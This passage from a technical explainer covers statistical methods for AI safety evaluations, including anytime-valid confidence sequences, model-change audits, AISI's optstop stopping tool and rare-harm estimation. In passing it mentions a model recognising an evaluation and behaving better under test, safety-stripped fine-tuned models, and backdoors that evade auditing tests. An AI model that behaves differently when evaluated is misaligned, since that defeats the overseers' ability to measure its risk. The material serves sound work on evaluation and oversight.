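Hsu and Shekhar combine this kind of betting with a table of earlier models' results. Their aim is an interval for the new model's average score on N questions. At each step, the evaluator predicts every answer, sets a probability q for asking each question, draws question i and records Z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimate from that single step is a weighted version of the earlier formula for correcting predictions:

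Φ = average prediction + (Z − prediction for i) / (N × qᵢ)

For every candidate score m, the evaluator then multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(Φ − m), where λ is the size and direction of the bet. The confidence sequence contains every m whose evidence is still below 20.

The evidence must never become negative, so the evaluator has to make small bets when the selection probabilities are very uneven. If the least likely question has one tenth of its probability under uniform sampling, the largest permitted bet is about five to ten times smaller.

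Their other construction uses a likelihood ratio, as the gambler did. A score of m could come from many patterns of right and wrong answers, so the evaluator compares the predictions with the pattern averaging m that is hardest to tell apart from them. If the evidence grows against even that pattern, it counts against m. Hsu and Shekhar prove that if the predictions are correct, no valid bet makes the evidence grow faster on average.

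Their software simplifies the theory by testing only a few hundred candidate scores. They warn that the result is not in general a valid confidence sequence, although its coverage was close to 95% in a few simulations. *CELEUS* describes a more cautious calculation that keeps the guarantee, and a team using these methods for a release decision would need something similar.

### What the guarantee depends on

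The evaluator must fix the selection probabilities and the bet before seeing the next outcome. A team that selects a case, sees the agent fail and only then decides how much to bet has no guarantee. The probabilities and the bet can depend on everything recorded so far, which is why the method works with adaptive selection. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same property for audits that search for failures.

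The decision to stop must also not use information about outcomes the team has not yet recorded. Suppose an engineer watching the live logs can tell when a run is about to fail, and always ends the test just before the first failure. If the true rate is 1%, the gambler's money when the test ends would average $5 instead of $1. The chance of passing $20 would still be at most 5%, because Ville's inequality applies to the most money the gambler ever holds. But the final amount would exaggerate the evidence, and combining it with results from other tests would carry the error into the combined result.

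Recording only some of the outcomes is worse. If the engineer deletes each run that is about to fail and carries on, every recorded run is clean, and the evidence passes 20 after 373 of them whatever the true rate. Parallel testing can accidentally have a similar effect. If clean runs finish sooner than failures, the first results will include too few failures. The team can avoid this by adding results in the order it launched the runs, even if that means waiting for a slow one.

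These intervals don't correct for a bad order, so the team still has to shuffle the cases or know the probability of selecting each one. On the earlier unshuffled file, for example, a confidence sequence would soon exclude the true rate of 2.3%.

### Forty benchmarks at once

A confidence sequence controls errors over time for one evaluation, but a suite has many. If a suite contains 40 evaluations, each with a 95% interval, about two of the intervals will miss the true value on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

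The simplest adjustment divides the 5% by 40, so that each interval has a 99.875% guarantee. This works even when the errors are related, as they may well be when one model takes all the tests. It makes an ordinary normal interval about 65% wider. In the betting example, the evidence has to reach 800 instead of 20, which takes 831 clean runs instead of 373.

The shares don't have to be equal. A team could reserve half of the 5% for its five most serious hazards and divide the rest among the other 35. Each of the five would then need 659 clean runs, and each of the other 35 would need 901. The team has to choose the shares before testing. Otherwise it could give the largest shares to whichever evaluations happened to look best.

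Whether an adjustment is necessary depends on the claim. Suppose the rule is to release the model only if all 40 evaluations show a failure rate below 1%. A model that is over the limit on one evaluation could be released only if that evaluation falsely showed a rate below 1%, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, so a threshold of 20 for each evaluation is enough. The adjustment is necessary when the team claims that all 40 intervals are correct, or when it selects the evaluations that passed and makes a claim about each.

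A less strict standard caps the expected share of the team's claims that are false. Sokolova and Sokolov describe a procedure for this called e-BH. With 40 evaluations and a cap of 5%, the team ranks the evaluations by evidence and finds the largest number k for which the top k all have evidence of at least 800/k. If 20 evaluations reach 40, the team can report all 20 as below the limit. Each needs 459 clean runs to reach 40, a little over half as many as under the equal split.

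Comparing models raises the same difficulty, because publishing a leaderboard means making a claim about every model on it. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) gives a range for each model's rank, and these ranges are valid for all models at all times. On the MMLU benchmark, the method determined whether each model belonged in the top three after 6.2% of a full evaluation. However, ordinary methods could establish more at an early check planned in advance.

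### Detecting that a model has changed

Developers often modify a model after testing it, and repeating the full suite each time may be too expensive. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to check whether a model's behaviour has changed since its last evaluation. The method gives the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier batches, detects differences between the two sets of scores and places the next bet. If the versions behave identically, the bets make no money on average. The test reports a change when the evidence reaches 20.

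To see whether the test worked, Richter and colleagues took three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained them further to remove their safety behaviour, saving ten altered versions of each. They tested every version 48 times with up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of attempts, and it detected larger changes with fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time over 4,000 prompts.

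Most updates change a model slightly, so a test that reacts to any difference may raise too many alarms. Richter and colleagues added a tolerance, ε, by dividing the gambler's winnings by exp(ε) for each prompt. One way to set ε is to measure how much the original model's scores change under different sampling settings. With ε set this way, the test always detected all five versions of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained on unrelated tasks, such as writing code. All five had become more toxic on average. In an experiment on translation, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translator in nearly all of 32 attempts after 100 samples.

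An alarm shows that the scores have changed by more than the tolerance, but not whether the new version is more dangerous or how often it fails, so the natural next step is to rerun the relevant evaluations. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because the test can only reject the hypothesis of no change, and a test that stops early may not have collected enough evidence to do so. Richter and colleagues also say that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a test with 500 prompts would have about a 5% chance of including it at least once. The method also needs a reliable way to score each answer, which exists for toxicity but not yet for behaviour such as deception.

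## Bayesian stopping at a target precision

A confidence sequence lets a team stop at any time, but it doesn't include a rule for when to stop. One option is to stop once the estimate is precise enough. In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool that applies this rule automatically during an evaluation. It uses Bayesian statistics, and its intervals offer a different kind of assurance from those in the previous section.

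### How optstop decides to stop

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before testing. Each result updates this distribution, and the updated version is called the posterior. A 97% credible interval is a range that holds 97% of the posterior probability. By default, optstop stops when this interval is narrower than 0.05, or roughly 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate.

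The tool applies this test to each case, which consists of repeated runs, and to each group of cases, which is usually one model on one evaluation. If the results for a case are consistent enough, the tool skips that case's remaining runs. If the estimate for the whole group is precise enough, it skips all remaining runs in the group, including those for cases it hasn't started.

For pass/fail scores, the group estimate comes from a hierarchical model:

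ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ

Here θᵢ is the chance that a run of case i scores 1, μ sets the typical level for the group, σ is how much the cases differ, and zᵢ is the position of case i within that spread. The analysis estimates all of these together. If a case has only two runs and both scored 1, its estimated θᵢ is still below 100%, because the model pulls the estimate towards those of the other cases. This pull weakens as the case accumulates runs. The group's score is the average of the θᵢ.

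Some groups would need an impractical number of runs to reach the target width. As a fallback, optstop fits a line to the most recent widths and stops if the line is almost flat. If neither rule stops a group, it runs to its full budget. Pilditch reports that the fallback would not have stopped any group in the main experiment under the default settings. The separate test of the fallback used a slope limit 100 times looser than the default.

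When the estimated score is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual width has to fall below 0.01. Pilditch added this rule because a short test can easily miss a rare success.

This caution applies only to low scores, so a team testing whether an agent deletes protected files must score a deletion as 1. If keeping the files scores 1 instead, a fairly safe agent scores around 99% and the caution never applies. The pass/fail model also can't assign any case a rate below 0.25%, so it isn't suitable for measuring a harm that occurs once in a thousand runs.

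### Sixty-eight clean runs

A simplified case shows how little a narrow interval can prove. Suppose every run has the same failure rate p, the prior is uniform (every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely), and the team has seen n runs with no failures. The 97% interval then runs from zero to

U = 1 − 0.03^(1/(n + 1))

Without the extra caution, the default rule would stop after 68 clean runs, when U first falls below 0.05. The estimate then meets the precision target, but the interval still includes failure rates of almost 5%. An agent that fails 2% of the time has about a 25% chance of completing 68 runs without a failure. With the fivefold caution, testing continues until there are 348 clean runs, when the upper end of the interval falls below 1%. The same agent has only about a 0.09% chance of completing that many runs without a failure.

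### What the validation covered

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering pass/fail scores, ratings from 0 to 10 and continuous scores, each at low, medium and high performance. Every setting had about 200 cases, each repeated ten times, for about 2,000 runs. The tool ran in shadow mode, which completes all the runs and records where it would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the score from all the runs by 0.006 on average.

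Nearly all of this saving came from cutting repetitions. In five settings, every case had run at least once before the tool stopped, so only repetitions were cut. The other four stopped after 54, 100, 142 and 152 runs, before finishing one pass through the cases. Stopping after one full pass of 200 runs would have saved 90% of the planned 2,000 runs, so leaving out cases added only 2 to 7 percentage points.

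An agent evaluation that runs each long task once has no repetitions to cut. AISI acknowledges that the tool may save fewer runs in leaner designs, but says even a few can be worth saving when each is expensive.

To check for bias, Pilditch pooled the nine settings and estimated that stopping early changed scores by +0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003. This is good evidence that cutting repetitions didn't push scores up or down, but weaker evidence about leaving out cases. The analysis compared each case's average at the stopping point with its average in the full run, so it excluded cases that the shortened run never reached. In the setting that stopped after 54 runs, that was 146 of the 200 cases. The average difference of 0.006 does include the unreached cases.

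An error of 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, would also matter more in a safety test than in these benchmarks. It is negligible for a score of 50% but large if the release limit is 2%. For 0-to-10 ratings, the tool tracks the most common rating instead of the average, so if most runs get a severity rating of 1 and a few get 9, the estimate stays at 1.

The lowest pass rate in the experiment was about 5%, so no setting triggered the extra caution. Pilditch tested the extra caution separately on simulated data, again with 200 cases and ten repetitions. In the hardest condition, the true rate was 0.65%. Without the extra caution, the tool stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the fivefold caution, it stopped after 910 runs with an estimate of 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used between 1,590 and 1,920 runs and gave only slightly better estimates.

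This test supports the fivefold factor but not the 1% trigger, because Pilditch had raised the trigger to 10% for the experiment. The uncautious version's estimate was 2.7% when it stopped, so the default 1% trigger wouldn't have started the caution in time if it uses that same estimate. The simplified case has the same problem, because after 68 clean runs the observed rate is zero but the posterior mean is 1/70, or 1.4%, which is still above the 1% trigger. A team that expects a very low rate should therefore raise the trigger or set a minimum number of runs.

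### Intervals labelled 94% that were right 80% of the time

Pilditch also simulated evaluations with a known true rate and checked how often the interval contained it. Intervals labelled 94% contained the true rate about 80% of the time when it was between 10% and 90%, and 78% of the time when it was 5% or 95%. They never contained a true rate of exactly 0 or 100%, because the statistical model can't produce those values. The simulations used fixed sample sizes, so early stopping didn't cause the shortfall.

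Pilditch attributes the low coverage to limited data and to the model's indirect estimate of the population's rate. The simulation's design suggests a more specific explanation. The interval describes the average of the cases in the test, but the simulation compared it with the rate in the larger population they were drawn from. With the chosen settings, sampling the cases adds exactly as much variance as the randomness between runs. An interval that allows only for the randomness between runs would then be too narrow by a factor of √2, so a 94% interval would contain the true rate about 82% of the time, close to what the simulations found.

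If this explanation is right, the intervals may be reasonable for a fixed file in which every case has run, but too narrow for claims about similar situations outside the file. They could also be too narrow for the file itself if the tool stops before running every case once, because the untested cases add further error.

### The dispute over stopping rules

A posterior provides a different guarantee from coverage. Suppose a team reports 3 failures in 100 runs. It might have planned 100 runs from the start, or planned to stop at the third failure. Under both plans, the probability of the data is a constant times p³(1 − p)⁹⁷, and the constant cancels when the team calculates the posterior. The same prior therefore gives the same posterior under both plans. But the estimate that is correct on average is 3/100, or 3.0%, under the first plan and 2/99, or 2.0%, under the second.

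Bayesians hold that the stopping plan is irrelevant to inference, and they call this the stopping-rule principle. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the Bayesian statistician Jimmie Savage, who heard the principle from his colleague Barnard in 1952 and thought it "a scandal" that anyone could propose something so wrong. He later found it hard to believe that anyone could resist it.

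Frequentists ask how often a procedure gives the right answer over many repetitions, and this does depend on when one stops. In *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, Zhou and Ji (2021) calculated how often researchers would wrongly declare a benefit if a drug had no effect and they stopped as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 95%. The error rate is 5% with one look at the data, 17% with ten looks, and 39% with 1,000.

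Bayesians reply that a researcher can't count on reaching the threshold. If the posterior probability of a benefit is now 94%, its expected value after the next patient is still 94%. They also object that the error rate is calculated as if the drug were useless, when nobody knows whether it is. Zhou and Ji quote Edwards and colleagues, who wrote in 1963 that it is appropriate to keep collecting data "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience".

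Stopping at a target width is less prone to this kind of error than stopping at a favourable result. The width depends almost entirely on the number of runs when the score is near 50%, but it depends heavily on the results when the score is near zero. In the simplified case, a test with no failures stops after 68 runs, but one failure among those 68 extends it to at least 104. The rule therefore tends to stop sooner when the agent has been lucky. At a true failure rate of 2%, a quarter of tests would stop at run 68 and report no failures, although their intervals would still contain 2%.

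The stopping-rule principle also requires a prior that doesn't depend on the data. Pilditch notes that optstop's case-level prior does depend on the data, so the principle doesn't strictly apply there. The argument for using this prior anyway is that its influence fades as runs accumulate. The group-level prior is fixed in advance, and Pilditch bases the more important stopping decisions on it.

### What each answer is worth to a regulator

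A regulator might want to know how many unsafe models would pass a test, or how many of the models that pass are unsafe. If passing requires 68 clean runs, a model that fails 6% of the time has about a 1.5% chance of passing, whatever other models are like. This frequentist probability is useful for setting a rule that applies to every developer, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular model that passed is safe.

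The Bayesian answer depends on the prior. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the failure rate is 6% or more is about 1.4% after 68 runs without a failure. But suppose nine in ten of the models submitted actually fail 6% of the time and the rest fail 0.1% of the time. About one in eight of the models that complete 68 runs without a failure would then have the 6% rate. The 1.4% figure is calculated correctly, but it is far too low for these models because the uniform prior is a poor match for their actual failure rates.

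If models' failure rates were distributed as the prior assumes, 97% intervals would contain the true rate 97% of the time under any stopping rule that used only the recorded results. Zhou and Ji likewise found that coverage of 95% intervals stayed near 95% when the prior matched reality, but fell with repeated looks at the data when it didn't. A developer may know its own models well enough to choose a good prior, but it also benefits from choosing a favourable one. A regulator therefore has reason to ask how the procedure performs when the prior is wrong.

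Zhou and Ji say that medical regulators generally expect evidence that a trial controls false positives, even if the trial is Bayesian. The trial of the BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccine used a Bayesian design with four planned interim checks, and its designers chose the stopping thresholds to keep the overall false-positive rate at 2.5%.

Some methods combine both approaches from the start. Schultzberg and Frånberg's *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes stopping a test based on a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If the hypothesis of no effect is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, because the Bayes factor behaves like the gambler's money in the previous section. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (2017) instead uses a prior to reduce the average number of runs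 while guaranteeing minimum coverage. Optstop's rule gives neither guarantee, so a developer who uses it for a release decision should also simulate the whole procedure at several plausible failure rates, including rates just above the limit.

### Why the cases must arrive in random order

Optstop assumes that the results within a group are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability would be the same in any order. This lets the model use the completed cases to predict the rest. Adaptive case selection breaks this assumption because the evaluator has chosen the completed cases for being unusual in some way. AISI's *Early Stopping*, the manual page for the Inspect feature that optstop plugs into, lists "adaptive difficulty" as one possible use. An evaluator who combined the two without correction could get a precise but wrong answer.

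In the earlier 1,000-case example, the most efficient split sent two thirds of the runs to the hard cases and corrected for this with weights. Optstop gives every tested case the same weight in the group average, so its estimate would centre on about 3.5% instead of the true 2.3%. Ling and colleagues similarly warn that adaptively chosen subsets may no longer represent the full benchmark.

A team can keep the results exchangeable by separating the easy and hard cases into two groups and shuffling each group. It can then combine the two groups' estimates, weighting each by the size of its group.

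### Planned looks at the same target

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies precision-based stopping with frequentist intervals. The method checks the results after each batch of examples and uses Pocock's correction to account for the repeated checks. On stored results from 206 models that process images and text, stopping at 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate took 20% of the examples, a target of 2 points took about 30%, and 1.5 points took about half.

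They also tried stopping when further examples barely narrowed the interval, as optstop's fallback does. This saved 44% and reduced precision by only 0.132 points. This is partly because the benchmark weights datasets of very different sizes equally, so the smallest and most variable ones limit the precision of the overall score.

Arviv and colleagues' method needs no prior, but it assumes independent results, a roughly normal test statistic and a number of looks at the data fixed in advance. The normal approximation is poor when failures are rare, so the method, like optstop's default settings, suits common behaviour better than rare harms.

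They also offer the option of stopping once the interval lies entirely above or below a chosen threshold, which fits a release decision better than a target width does. If the release limit is a 2% failure rate, an interval from 3% to 9% is too wide for optstop's default target but already shows that the model is over the limit. After 68 runs without a failure, the interval from 0 to just under 5% meets the target but still contains the 2% limit, so it doesn't settle the release decision.

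## Rare harms and the limits of any affordable run

For some harms, even a 2% failure rate would be far too high, because a widely used model answers so many requests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

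### The rule of three

If an agent fails each run with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. The next table shows the limit for three sample sizes and how many failures to expect in later use if the true rate equals the limit.

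| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Failures in a million uses | Failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10,000 |

The true rate could be anywhere between zero and the limit. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, so 3,000 clean runs barely distinguish it from a model that never fails. A team would need three billion clean runs to bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses. Those runs would cost about $5.5 billion at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per run.

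The rule applies only if the results don't influence when testing stops. Otherwise the team needs a higher limit, as in the earlier betting example. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

### What a clean run is worth as evidence

An upper limit doesn't show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two hypotheses, one in which the model fails at a worrying rate p₁ and one in which it fails at an acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio of n clean runs is

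Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model has the worrying rate are the old odds multiplied by Λ. Suppose the team thinks the two rates, p₁ = 1% and p₀ = 0.5%, are equally likely. After a clean run through the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Λ is 0.073, and the probability of the worrying rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 43%.

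Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean runs needed to bring the likelihood ratio down to a target τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀)

The next table gives Kaur's results when the acceptable rate is half the worrying one.

| Worrying rate | Runs to halve the odds | Runs to cut the odds tenfold | Runs to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
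| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column applies depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times worse, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the team should release only after testing has cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100.

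Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. If a team can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run can halve the odds only when the worrying rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The boundary depends on the standard chosen. If the team wants to cut the odds tenfold, the boundary rises to 4.6 in 100,000. If the team wants to halve the odds and compares the worrying rate with a rate of almost zero, instead of one half as high, the boundary falls to about 0.7 in 100,000. Under any of these standards, the boundary is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so meeting the same standard for a harm one-tenth as common takes ten times as many prompts.

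Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure, and finds that at a worrying rate of 1% the clean run through AdvBench is the stronger evidence. A single failure is also evidence for the lower rate in this case, because 520 prompts would produce about five failures at a rate of 1% and about three at 0.5%. When the worrying rate is 0.001%, however, a clean run leaves the odds of that rate almost unchanged, while one failure nearly doubles them.

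### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result on a suite with at least 299 prompts, and seven of the eight are that large. None is large enough to keep the chance below 5% for a model with a 0.1% failure rate. Such a model would have a 73% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 59% on AdvBench and 12% on the largest suite.

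Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, the eight suites would detect that difference 15% to 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the failure rates, so it doesn't rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

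### Prompts that fail together

All these figures assume that the runs are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on others.

Suppose a benchmark has 3,000 prompts, made from 120 templates with 25 versions each. A model fails every version of one template in a hundred and never fails on the rest, so its failure rate is 1%. If the prompts were independent, a run with no failures would be almost impossible. But the benchmark effectively contains only 120 independent tests, and the chance that none of the templates is a bad one is 0.99^120, or 30%. After a run with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% if it is applied to the 3,000 prompts, but the correct limit is about 2.5%, based on the 120 templates.

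Real prompts are usually less closely related. Survey statisticians estimate the effect by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts are worth about 880 and the upper limit rises to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends an interval that models the correlation directly.

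Repeated runs of the same prompt cause the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful, which would be very unlikely if every response had the same small chance of failure. A team with a limited budget for testing a rare harm therefore learns more from new templates than from new versions of old ones or from repeats.

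The upper limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

### Better tests instead of more prompts

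The likelihood ratio depends on how differently safe and unsafe models behave in the test, so a test that distinguishes them better can replace many prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a test produces the harm if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. A single test that doesn't produce the harm has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If a skilled tester would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine (0.1/0.9). The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful response, if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. If the tester would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attempt cuts the odds by only a third, and five failures would be weaker evidence than one failure in the first case.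 These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

One attempt here means the tester's whole campaign, even if it includes a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply. The team can estimate q₁ by running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better as a result.

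A grader that counts partial compliance as well as complete harmful answers can also help, because this broader event is more common and takes fewer prompts to measure. The team then has to work out what the rate of the broader event implies about the rate of complete harmful answers.

### Forecasting from near misses

A grader usually records only whether the model failed, but a query that produced a safe answer may have had a substantial chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest elicitation probability tends to grow as the model receives more queries, and their method forecasts that growth from a small sample.

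It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. It then fits a straight line relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extends the line to rarer queries. If the relationship stays linear, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. The next table uses invented numbers and a factor of two thirds.

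| Number of queries | Typical highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

A team that ran each of these 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the elicitation probabilities suggest that among a million similar queries, at least one would have a substantial chance of causing harm.

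Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful response, which takes a single pass through the model. Estimating the chance of any harmful response took 100 to 500 samples per query, so they tested those forecasts on a smaller scale.

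The method assumes that the same straight line continues far beyond the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be too low if the sample misses a rare, especially dangerous kind of query, because the line then describes only the ordinary ones. If one query in a hundred million is of the dangerous kind, a test of a million queries will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and for all eleven models it underestimated the highest chance of a response beginning with an offensive word.

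They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Because the training changes the model, a developer would have to do it before the final safety tests.

Stopping early does limited damage to a forecast if the queries are in random order. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about seven with 100 queries and about six with 1,000. If the queries run in file order, an interruption could leave a whole kind of dangerous query out of the sample, and the remaining scores might still fit a line well.

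### Importance sampling

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million ordinary runs, according to Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Importance sampling needs fewer because it deliberately runs more of the cases that are likely to fail. As in active testing, each result gets a weight to correct for the uneven selection:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ fᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

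Here fᵢ is 1 if case xᵢ produces a failure and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of drawing xᵢ in ordinary testing, and Q is the probability of drawing it under the altered selection, called the proposal.

Kim and colleagues tested models on school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated, and on one problem 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method starts with uniform sampling, then makes the values found in failures more likely, repeating this step ten times. It also draws between 10% and 50% of cases from the original distribution so that no weight becomes extreme.

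For one model and problem, this method needed 156 times fewer runs to produce an equally narrow interval. For many other combinations, it reduced the number of runs by a factor of one to five, and the reduction was smallest where failures were spread widely. Kim and colleagues calculated these reductions at the best settings they found, which a team running the method once would have to guess. The estimates with about 1% relative error were for failure rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, at least ten times the rate in their opening example.

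In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the query fixed and change the model instead. They sample answers from an altered version that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This requires access to the model's weights. On benchmarks of harmful requests and misaligned behaviour, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The main comparison used 10,000 ordinary answers per query and left out queries where none of those answers was harmful, so it is only a weak test of the method on much rarer failures.

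The experiments also show how much harm a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to other wordings.

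### A low estimate with a small error

Importance sampling works only if the proposal distribution gives every kind of failure some chance of being sampled. In theory, any chance above zero is enough, but in a run of limited length, the proposal must also produce each important kind often enough for the team to see it.

Suppose the coding agent deletes protected files to free disk space in 1 run in a million and while cleaning up after an error in 9 runs in a million, so the true rate is 10 in a million. The team's altered agent deletes them to free space in 20% of runs, but while cleaning up after an error in only 1 run in 100,000. The team plans 300,000 runs of the altered agent and has to stop after 1,000.

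The team will have seen about 200 deletions to free space. Each has a weight of 0.000001/0.2, so together they give an estimate of 1 in a million, with a standard error of about 6%. There is a 99% chance that the team will have seen no deletions after an error, in which case it would report a tenth of the true rate, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 in a million. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single deletion after an error would raise the estimate to about 900 in a million. The method is correct on average, but nearly every run of this length gives a narrow interval around an estimate that is far too low.

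The full 300,000 runs would contain about three file deletions after an error. After 30,000 runs, the team would still have a 74% chance of seeing none. Mixing in the original agent, as Kim and colleagues do with cases, wouldn't solve this, because the original agent deletes files after an error only once in about 110,000 runs.

The usual error estimate can't reveal the problem, because the team calculates it from the failures already seen. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns that a poorly chosen proposal can seriously underestimate a probability while the sample variance looks normal. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that a small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for the method to have settled on the right answer.

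Seeing more failures does not guarantee a better estimate of their rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports examples from tests of insecure code. On one task, an importance-sampling estimate from 1,024 runs of an altered model was only 1.3% of the directly counted rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of that rate. None of the failing programs in the direct count appeared in the altered model's sample. In another experiment, making failures more common produced an estimate 283 times too low. The new sample did not include the one program that had supplied 99.1% of the estimate at a milder setting.

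Another version of the method, described in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, searches for inputs that trigger a chosen output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest outputs, such searches often find no triggering input and return an estimate of exactly zero. They argue that a safety audit may reasonably penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Under such a penalty, a method that tended to overestimate could score better than a less biased one.

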